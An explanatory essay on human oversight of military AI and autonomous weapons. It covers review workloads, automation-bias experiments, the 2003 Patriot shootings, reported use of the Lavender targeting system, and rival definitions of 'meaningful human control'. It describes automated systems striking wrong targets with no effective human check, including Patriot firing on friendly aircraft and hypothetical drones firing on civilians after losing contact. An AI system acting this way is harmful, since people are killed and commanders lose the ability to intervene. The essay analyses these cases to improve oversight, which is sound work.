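No one in these studies had to judge whether a strike would be lawful or wise. At Fort Campbell, printed tags represented civilians, enemies and bombs. The robots' cameras could read the tags easily, and the software used each tag's code to identify what it represented. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the commander's workload could increase if recognition were less reliable, or if the commander used live video to check what the robots had found.

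A swarm can detect objects much faster than a person can judge them. In one run with 100 robots, Northrop Grumman's swarm detected about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. If a person had needed 30 seconds to judge each tag, judging them all would have taken five hours.

Group commands help little when robots attack different targets. A single order can send 20 robots to search a wood, but if they are to strike 20 different targets, someone has to consider each target separately because different people are near each one.

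Some made-up figures show what this means for staffing. Suppose 40 robots each raise one strike request an hour, and a person needs three minutes to review each request:

40 × 3 minutes = 120 minutes of review per hour

That is enough work to keep two people fully occupied. In the queue model, the average wait is 80 seconds with three reviewers and 16 seconds with four.

Requests may also come in bursts. If ten robots find a convoy at the same moment, two reviewers will need 12 minutes to reach the last pair of requests. By then the convoy could be far away. Software could save time by merging requests about the same vehicle, if it matched the sightings correctly.

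The three-minute review time is also an assumption. A drone approaching a warship over open sea might take only seconds to assess, while a launcher beside a village could take much longer. A planner would need to measure review times for the targets the unit expected to face, including the difficult cases.

Having one person both tend robots and review requests would make each job harder. An operator who makes 20-second visits to robots would miss nine visits during a three-minute review. Requests would also have to wait while the operator was overloaded. At 40 requests an hour, almost three would arrive during a spell of overload as long as the longest one at Fort Campbell.

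With three-minute reviews, one reviewer can keep up with at most 20 of these robots. Cutting the review to one minute would raise the limit to 60. When the operator is only moving robots, a shorter interaction usually means that the interface has improved. But a strike review might be shorter because the software gathered the evidence in one place or because the reviewer stopped checking for civilians, and the fan-out would be 60 either way.

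## Does approving a machine's recommendation count as deciding?

When an officer approves a recommended strike, the log looks the same whether the officer weighed the case or clicked out of habit. One way to tell whether the approval was a decision is to ask if the officer would probably have refused the recommendation had it been wrong. If not, the software in effect made the choice.

Suppose software recommends that an officer strike a launcher at the edge of a wood. For approval to count as deciding, the officer needs enough time to look at the evidence, and some of that evidence has to be independent of the software. Having ten minutes doesn't help if the officer can see only the software's own label. Knowing how the software goes wrong, for instance that it mistakes crane lorries for launchers, also helps a great deal. The officer also has to be free to say no without first proving the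 software wrong.

The person at the screen has very little control over the conditions for meaningful oversight. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that these are largely fixed once a system is in service. Ding (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about military accidents, where the way forces developed their systems made users likely to fail.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because no alert appeared. For example, an officer might strike a bus that the software has labelled a launcher. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice, such as a correct warning that a suspected launcher is a bus.

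In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to such advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds per aircraft and some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

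The rate at which people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a "beginner's bubble", in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

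That interpretation goes a bit beyond the data, because the rate counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. The people who did badly in practice provide better evidence. Among them, changed answers were right about half the time for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

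In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These appear to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on the study's statistical model.

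In about 45% of all trials, people in both groups kept their first answer after correct advice, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. The advice was correct only about half the time, so people did so in roughly nine out of ten trials with correct advice. Many had presumably been right already and had no reason to switch, so the 45% figure probably overstates how much they distrusted the software.

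The cadets' training may explain why they followed less bad advice. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human. They were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%. The difference in following bad advice remains after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, but the model can't adjust for how West Point selects its cadets or for the three years between the two surveys. A cadet identifying drawings for course credit is also under far less pressure than an air-defence crew that believes a missile is coming at it.

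### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They checked by sending the Tornado an IFF (friend-or-foe) challenge and got no reply. But the software already treated a missing reply as a sign of a missile, so the check added little independent evidence. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all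 coalition aircraft used.

Other units might have recognised the jet, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The crew also had little reason to suspect the software. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service (2004).

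In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The public accounts don't settle which mode the crew was using. The British summary refers to the crew launching the missile, while the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. If so, having a person in the loop did not prevent those errors.

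After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a "second look" before any shot. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. A battalion-level officer who did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. A launcher fired at once, and the interceptor, with no missile to hit, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

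So a person gave the order that led to the shot without deciding to shoot. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command took no disciplinary action, according to Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

Patriot engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But two of the 11 targets it engaged were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Defense Science Board concluded that an automatic protocol designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control. A crew that knew only Patriot's record against missiles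 would have been far too confident in the next alert.

### Lavender

The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be approaching. The Israeli intelligence officers who reportedly approved targets from a system called Lavender were instead under pressure from commanders who wanted more targets.

In April 2024, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists early in the war and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

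According to Ynetnews, the sources also said that the army approved Lavender's extensive use after checking a random sample and finding the system 90% accurate. At that rate, 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked would be marked wrongly. Checking that they were male would catch any women among them but not a man whom the system had mistaken for a militant, so spending 20 minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would have made little difference.

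The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that analysts must verify each target independently, according to The Washington Times (2024).

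The military confirms that Lavender exists and that analysts consult it. It also has a standing order to check targets independently, but the order doesn't show whether people followed it under pressure. The sweeping approval, the accuracy figure and the 20 seconds all come from unnamed sources, and the 20 seconds is one person's description of their own practice. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the military's systems.

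Later reporting has not settled the matter. A Washington Post investigation in December 2024 found that senior Israeli officers had debated whether AI tools' recommendations got enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post. Kahn and colleagues cite the same investigation in their paper on the cadets, and think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders did much of the deciding when they set that level, before any particular name came up.

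### What a quick review catches

If a review is too short, the reviewer may approve recommendations that are wrong. In a made-up example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a hurried reviewer catches 30% of the errors. The reviewer stops 15 wrong recommendations and approves the other 35.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 1,000 targets takes about 5.6 hours. At 10 minutes each, it takes 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work for one person. If the slower review caught 80% of the errors, it would miss only 10. The extra 161 hours would prevent 25 wrong strikes, or about six and a half hours of review for each one prevented. That seems a small amount of time to avoid striking the wrong house, but careful review of 1,000 targets a day would take at least 21 full-time reviewers.

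Some other arrangements give these results, if a recommendation is dropped whenever any reviewer objects:

| Arrangement | Hours of review | Wrong recommendations passed |
|---|---|---|
| One hurried reviewer | 5.6 | 35 |
| One careful reviewer | 167 | 10 |
| Two hurried reviewers who miss different errors by chance | 11 | about 25 |
| Two hurried reviewers who miss the same errors | 11 | 35 |
| Careful review of the 200 least certain cases, which contain 40 of the errors, and hurried review of the rest | 38 | 15 |
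| The same, but the 200 cases contain only 10 of the errors | 38 | 30 |

The number of people or hours explains only part of the difference. The results depend just as much on whether the second reviewer has different evidence from the first and whether the software assigns low confidence to the cases it gets wrong.

### Do the remedies work?

After the Tornado shooting, commanders tried adding a second reviewer, but the F/A-18 case shows the main weakness of that remedy. Ricks reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were right if they all relied on the same kind of radar data. A reviewer who could see the flight plans of friendly aircraft would have been more useful than a third radar operator.

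Extra approval can also take too long. After the second shooting, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because such missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain permission.

Showing reviewers the software's uncertainty would help them spend their time where it matters most, as in the table. But software can report high confidence in a wrong answer, and the Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for a missile. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Designs that make users verify the output seem to work better.

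In one such design, the person records a judgement before seeing the machine's. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, and some people still dropped a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the order helps. It probably helps, because a reviewer who has already written "bus" has to notice the disagreement when the software labels the target "launcher". However, judging 1,000 targets independently takes about as long as it would without the software. A headquarters might therefore reserve this method for the most dangerous strikes, or for a random sample.

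Supervisors could at least test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors. If they slipped 20 recommendations they knew were wrong into the 1,000 and the reviewer caught six, they could estimate that the reviewer was catching about 30% of real errors. With so few planted errors the estimate would be rough, since a reviewer who catches 30% on average could easily catch anywhere from two to ten of the 20. The planted errors would also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and supervisors would need a foolproof way to keep any that the reviewer approved from being carried out.

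Training has the most support, although the evidence is mixed. The cadets did better than the public, but in the survey of nine countries, people with a modest background in AI relied on AI more than people with almost none. A short introductory course could conceivably make matters worse. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on "rote drills" before 2003 and recommends practising on hard cases that teach crews when to trust the system. The Army has since added incidents like the 2003 shootings to its training and teaches operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned, and that crews moved on before they became truly proficient.

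### Are people any better without the machine?

Some of the worst errors happen when people ignore correct information from a machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did with the airliner's altitude. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators would be overwhelmed if they handled each missile themselves.

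The Israeli military makes a similar argument about targeting. It told The Washington Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and "raised the accuracy of the human-led process", according to The Jerusalem Post. Even if that is true of each strike, more people could die if the number of strikes rises. Suppose that analysts working by hand produce 100 targets, of which 8 are wrong. With the software and the hurried reviewer from the example, they approve 985, of which 35 are wrong. The error rate falls from 8% to under 4%, but the number of wrong strikes more than quadruples. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the same article, likewise attributes a higher death count to the combination of speed and doubtful accuracy.

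Better software would reduce the number of wrong strikes, but it could also make the reviewer less attentive. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and the reviewer, having seen hardly any mistakes, caught only one. Nine wrong strikes would go ahead instead of 35. Most people, including those living near the targets, would prefer that result. But the reviewer would make almost no difference, and the decision that mattered would be the earlier one to rely on the software. Whoever made that decision would need to know how often the software is wrong and which people it tends to be wrong about.

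## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known name for a rule that people must control the use of force. Its supporters agree that having a person present isn't enough, but they disagree about what else is required. Such a rule has to specify whose control counts, over what, and at what moment. For example, an officer who clicks through hundreds of software recommendations may decide very little compared with the commander who chose to rely on the software.

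### From a campaign group to the treaty talks

In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". The campaign group Article 36 welcomed the promise and took it to rule out fully autonomous weapons. But the group's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that a British doctrine note from 2011 cast doubt on the promise. The note described letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and said this could be legal. The government also had not explained what human control involved. Someone sets at least some of the mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, and Article 36 considered this clearly insufficient as human control.

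The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Planners and operators would need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and the reasons for proposing a particular target. A person would have to start the attack with a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. The paper appeared on 23 April 2013, when the group was hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

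*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that meaningful human control emerged as a major theme in May 2014, when states first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UNIDIR also held a meeting on the concept that month. Human Rights Watch (2016) takes the phrase to mean human control over selecting and engaging targets, but this leaves open how much control is enough.

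That openness probably helped the phrase spread. Supporters of a ban could treat it as a test that autonomous weapons would fail, while governments with automatic air defences could say they already met it. Diplomats have since changed the wording, and the CCW's expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026).

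### Judging each attack

A made-up case helps compare the accounts. A commander sends an armed drone to search a wood for two hours and strike any missile launcher it finds. Staff have checked that nobody lives in the wood, and a lawyer has approved the mission. The drone recognised launchers reliably in tests, but the commander knows it can't recognise people. Soon after launch, jamming cuts the radio link. Ninety minutes later, a family parks beside a launcher, and the drone fires and kills them.

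A background paper by Article 36 (2016), written for remarks by Moyes, starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, doesn't have real control. The word "meaningful" marks a threshold somewhere above this kind of button-pressing.

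The paper then proposes four key elements of control:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand how it works.
- Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where they will use it. This includes the target profile, which may cover objects the commander doesn't want to hit.
- A person has to exercise judgement and act at the right time, and may need to be able to intervene later.
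- The commander must be accountable, and so must the wider organisation that supplies the technology and the information.

The drone in the wood did what its tests had predicted, but in Moyes's paper predictability depends on both the machine and its surroundings. When surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer operation always means less control, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change. Suppose a car stops somewhere in the wood once every ten hours on average, at random. The chance of at least one car stopping in the search area is about 18% during a two-hour search of the whole wood and about 1% during a half-hour search of a quarter of it.

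Article 36 ties control to the individual attack because the law of armed conflict requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. An attack can include several targets, but if everything a weapon did in a region over a week counted as one attack, a single very general judgement would satisfy the rule. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" in this way. A more capable machine would not remove this worry, since the law requires people to make the judgement.

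The argument is strong, but it sets no limit in hours or square kilometres. A commander could say that striking any launcher in one wood in one afternoon is a single attack. A critic could reply that each launcher requires its own judgement, because different people may be near it. Much of the disagreement over the drone is about which of them is right.

### Knowing enough to judge the law

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS, start from weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide. Sensors and computers supply all the information, and a computer guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot clearly in control. They contrast the pilot with someone in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb comes on. Unlike that person, the pilot uses the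 sensor data, along with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, to judge whether the shot is lawful.

They derive three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, designers, testers and trainers have done enough to make the weapon controllable in practice. Not everyone involved needs all of this information. A pilot, for example, may rely on other people's approval of a target, and those people are then responsible for that approval.

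Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. In 2014 the committee called for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They argue that a definition most past weapons would fail can't show what is new about autonomy.

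The comparison with a rock works less well for a weapon that spends two hours searching for targets. A rock lands within seconds and can't pick another target, so the thrower's information has little time to become outdated. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a faulty autonomous weapon could strike many wrong targets, but they address this danger through design, testing and training instead of requiring a way to recall the weapon.

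By their standard, the commander may well have had control of the drone, because the decision was conscious and the commander knew what the drone couldn't detect. The answer depends on whether "nobody lives in the wood" was enough information to judge the strike lawful when people could still drive in.

Horowitz and Scharre take no position on whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or just a way to ensure that people can obey existing ones. CNAS (2015) likewise told the CCW that its points did not settle whether states should adopt the concept.

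### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory from moral philosophy, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, of when people are responsible for what they do. According to this theory, the process behind an action has to be the person's own and able to respond to strong reasons for or against the action. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of help on the street, for example, may recognise a strong reason to go outside but be unable to act on it. The paper treats an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapts the theory into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

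Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. We can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. The commander would have wanted the drone to fire if only soldiers had been beside the launcher, but to wait if a family was there. The drone would have fired in both cases, so it fails the condition. It would also fail on a day when no family came, so a good result doesn't prove that the drone was under human control.

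They illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures, so it would have labeled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a drone that has only struck launchers in empty woods may have a perfect record without being able to avoid civilians.

Engineers could improve tracking by giving the drone sensors that recognise people and software that holds fire when they do. Commanders could also improve it by changing the drone's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, if soldiers closed every road into the wood, a drone that couldn't recognise people would rarely need to.

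Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. The drone's commander meets this condition if he or she knows the drone's limits and accepts responsibility for the strike.

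Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account falls between two older positions. Some scholars require an operator to make a decision close in time to each attack, while Mark Roorda argues that following NATO's targeting procedures properly can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can have control from a distance, but they doubt that a procedure guarantees it, because a general who is ordered to assess an autonomous weapon before using it may not be able to. The general would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering, its ability to operate lawfully in that place and the staff's ability to switch it off, among other things.

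Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are less clear about whose reasons count. They allow the reasons to come from commanders, designers or legislators. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon serves that commander's aims. That makes sense for identifying who is to blame, but it means that the same drone could fail the tracking condition under a commander who cares about civilians and pass it under one who doesn't. They say that meaningful control is necessary but doesn't make a system good. A rule to protect civilians would therefore also have to specify which reasons the weapon must respond to.

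### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Suppose instead that the engineers know the drone can't recognise people, but assume that choosing a safe place to use it is the commander's job. The commander accepts responsibility for the mission but believes that the drone will hold fire near people. No single person both knows the drone's limitation and accepts responsibility for the mission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap of this kind, in which nobody intends any misuse.

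A law that simply made the commander liable would not solve the problem. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently, so courts might find such a law hard to enforce. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend training commanders in what their weapons can't do, and designing systems so that users can check those limits themselves.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that a hierarchy of people always makes the decisions up to deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They are right that people made the decisions, but a complete chain doesn't show that anyone in it knew enough to be responsible. Gaps may still be rarer than the phrase suggests. Engineers who could easily have warned the commander may be responsible for not doing so. The hardest cases are those in which everyone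 took reasonable care and the machine failed in a way nobody could have expected.

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had very little influence. Because this happens, having someone to punish is poor evidence that anyone was in control. Researchers call the person blamed a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that blame tends to fall on the operator closest to the system unless organisations assign responsibility explicitly. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the Patriot shooting of April 2003 may be an example.

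### Control across an organisation

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, looks at how the idea of meaningful human control fits actual military operations. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that doesn't represent the organisation's official position, gives an earlier version of the argument. It describes a crewed F-16 sent to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided bombs. The night is cloudy, with heavy rain, and the pilot can't see the target.

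Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommendation of which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already examined and approved the target. The pilot flies within range, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

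Ekelhof thinks it is better to ask how the whole military organisation controls its important targeting decisions than to look only at the cockpit. A strict account of the cockpit alone might conclude that this ordinary strike lacked meaningful human control, but control is spread over the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons. An autonomous weapon may change only some of these jobs.

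When control is spread widely, relevant knowledge may never reach the person who needs it. Article 36 accepts that many people and machines can supply information, but insists that at some point someone must understand the aim, the technology and the context together in order to make an informed judgement. Before the strike on the school in Minab, many people had contributed to the decision, but nobody connected the analyst's note with the target record. Ekelhof's account explains where to look for control, but the involvement of many people doesn't show that they had it.

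A NATO research group called HFM-330 reached a similar view after four years of work. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, give its working description. People have control when they can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to achieve a desired effect or to prevent an undesired one. They also list six dimensions of control from an earlier NATO team, each of which is a matter of degree:

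- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
- ability to change the system's behaviour
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- ability to predict what the system will do in its surroundings

The drone's commander understood the system well and had plenty of choice before launch, but could not influence the drone after the link failed. Boardman and McNeish accept that control in advance may be the only kind available when an enemy jams the radio, a threat arrives too quickly or one person has too many systems to supervise. Earlier choices, such as those about testing, training data, the user interface and the rules of engagement, then matter more. Boardman and McNeish also warn against "nominal" control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, without giving them the time or knowledge to affect the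 outcome.

NATO released the group's final report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the report treats control as part of a complex system of people, organisations and technology, and identifies 17 possible methods for securing it. These include design guidelines, training and measures of how well people understand a situation. The group says there is no universal solution.

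The six dimensions of control are a useful guide for people who build and buy weapons, but they are harder to turn into a rule because they don't settle whether excellent training can make up for having no time to intervene.

### Judgement instead of control

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz and Scharre report that, to support such judgment, its directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, protection against tampering and proper training. In the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, Lena Trabucco makes a legal case against going further. The law of armed conflict requires weapons and their use to comply with its rules, but does not explicitly require human control. If a weapon passes a legal review, little suggests that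 such control is a separate obligation.

Supporters of "meaningful" reply that "appropriate" is no clearer. Article 36 says that states would still have to define what people must be able to do, whichever adjective they chose. It prefers "meaningful" partly because "appropriate" suggests that the standard changes with the context.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" probably matters more. The drone's commander exercised judgement at launch, but by the time the family arrived, a better judgement would have changed nothing. Article 36 argues that people need some form of control to act on the judgement that the law requires. The American wording allows a commander to treat a two-hour search without a radio link as inappropriate, but doesn't require it.

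### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. An autonomous machine would likewise act within the commander's intent. Kate Devitt had earlier used the term for a system of instructions prepared in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

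They object to control on practical grounds. Control often depends on a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person can cancel out the machine's speed advantage. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to meet a requirement for control.

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and the ability to intervene, which is narrower than several of the accounts they want to replace. A defence of the concept from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replies that Moyes never required physical control over the weapon, and that human control includes the rules and structures people create to manage war. On this view, control already includes much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command.

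Treating a machine as a subordinate is also a problem. Hepworth and colleagues include an assessment of which principles of mission command could apply to machines. In that assessment, mutual trust can't apply, and shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only in part. A soldier in the wood would probably see the family and realise that the commander didn't want them dead, even if the order never mentioned them. The soldier could also be punished for firing anyway. The drone can't understand what the order left out, so someone has to anticipate it.

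### The operator's mind

Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". The user should be present, conscious and undistracted, and should recognise when tiredness, stress or bias is affecting their judgement. Psychologists call this awareness of one's own thinking metacognition. An interface could encourage it by making the user check other sources for signs of nearby civilians before approving an attack. After a strike, investigators could ask whether the user had been attentive and questioned the machine's advice.

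Focusing on mindfulness addresses a weakness in accounts that emphasise equipment and procedures, because an officer may have ten minutes, good evidence and a working "no" button but still approve every request without thinking. Holland Michel acknowledges that it may be too late to change the diplomatic vocabulary, and suggests at least using mindfulness to evaluate whether control is meaningful.

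Defenders of the older accounts can reply that these already require an active mind. Article 36 excludes people who press a button without "cognitive clarity or awareness", and Horowitz and Scharre require conscious decisions. Attention alone is also not enough, because a fully alert operator who sees only a wrong label on a screen may still strike the wrong vehicle. If a mindful act can't be rushed, as Holland Michel claims, a crew with a minute to stop a missile would find the standard hard to meet.

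### Judgement built into the design

Other critics think the debate focuses too much on the operator. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data and the interface, while commanders decide where, when and against what to use the weapon. Operators guide, observe and stop it, but they may have the least control because they can be overloaded, bored or too slow.

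In an imaginary example from the Modern War Institute article, a drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and asks the operator for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six non-combatants die. Trabucco thinks it is wrong to ask only whether the operator had control, because a planner had authorised such strikes in remote areas and developers had designed the drone's behaviour.

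The same article criticizes each of Article 36's original requirements. It argues that the law already requires adequate information, that accountability comes too late to affect how the weapon behaves, and that requiring a positive human action for every attack sacrifices the benefits of autonomy. But in Trabucco's own example, requiring positive action would have saved the six people, though it would have meant losing the target. Somebody had designed the drone to fire when it received no answer, which supports the case for examining design, but the example also shows why advocates want a person to approve each attack.

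The reply about accountability is that people who know they will have to answer for a weapon have a reason to check it in advance. This is partly why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require tracing. On design, Article 36 holds that programming legal judgements into a machine abandons the case-by-case assessment that the law expects of people. An engineer who programs a drone to hold fire near anyone it can't identify still can't know whether a family will be in a particular wood next year.

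### One strike under each account

The accounts differ on the drone mainly because some allow a judgement made before launch to cover the whole search, while others require the weapon or a person to respond to what happens after launch. None of them discusses this case, so the answers in the last column are inferences.

| Account | Before launch | During operation | Afterwards | Was the drone under meaningful human control? |
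|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Predictable technology, accurate information and a human judgement on each attack | A way to intervene if the weapon operates for long | Accountability for the commander and the wider system | Probably not, because two hours without contact was too long |
| Horowitz and Scharre | An informed, conscious decision; testing and training | No general requirement to be able to abort | Each person answers for their own part | Yes, if the check of the wood was enough to judge the strike lawful |
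| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility | Behaviour that responds to the relevant moral reasons | An outcome that leads back to that person | No, because it would have fired whoever was there |
| Ekelhof | Planning, legal review and target approval | Often only a small role for the operator | Damage assessment by the operator and others | Depends on how well the organisation planned and approved the mission |
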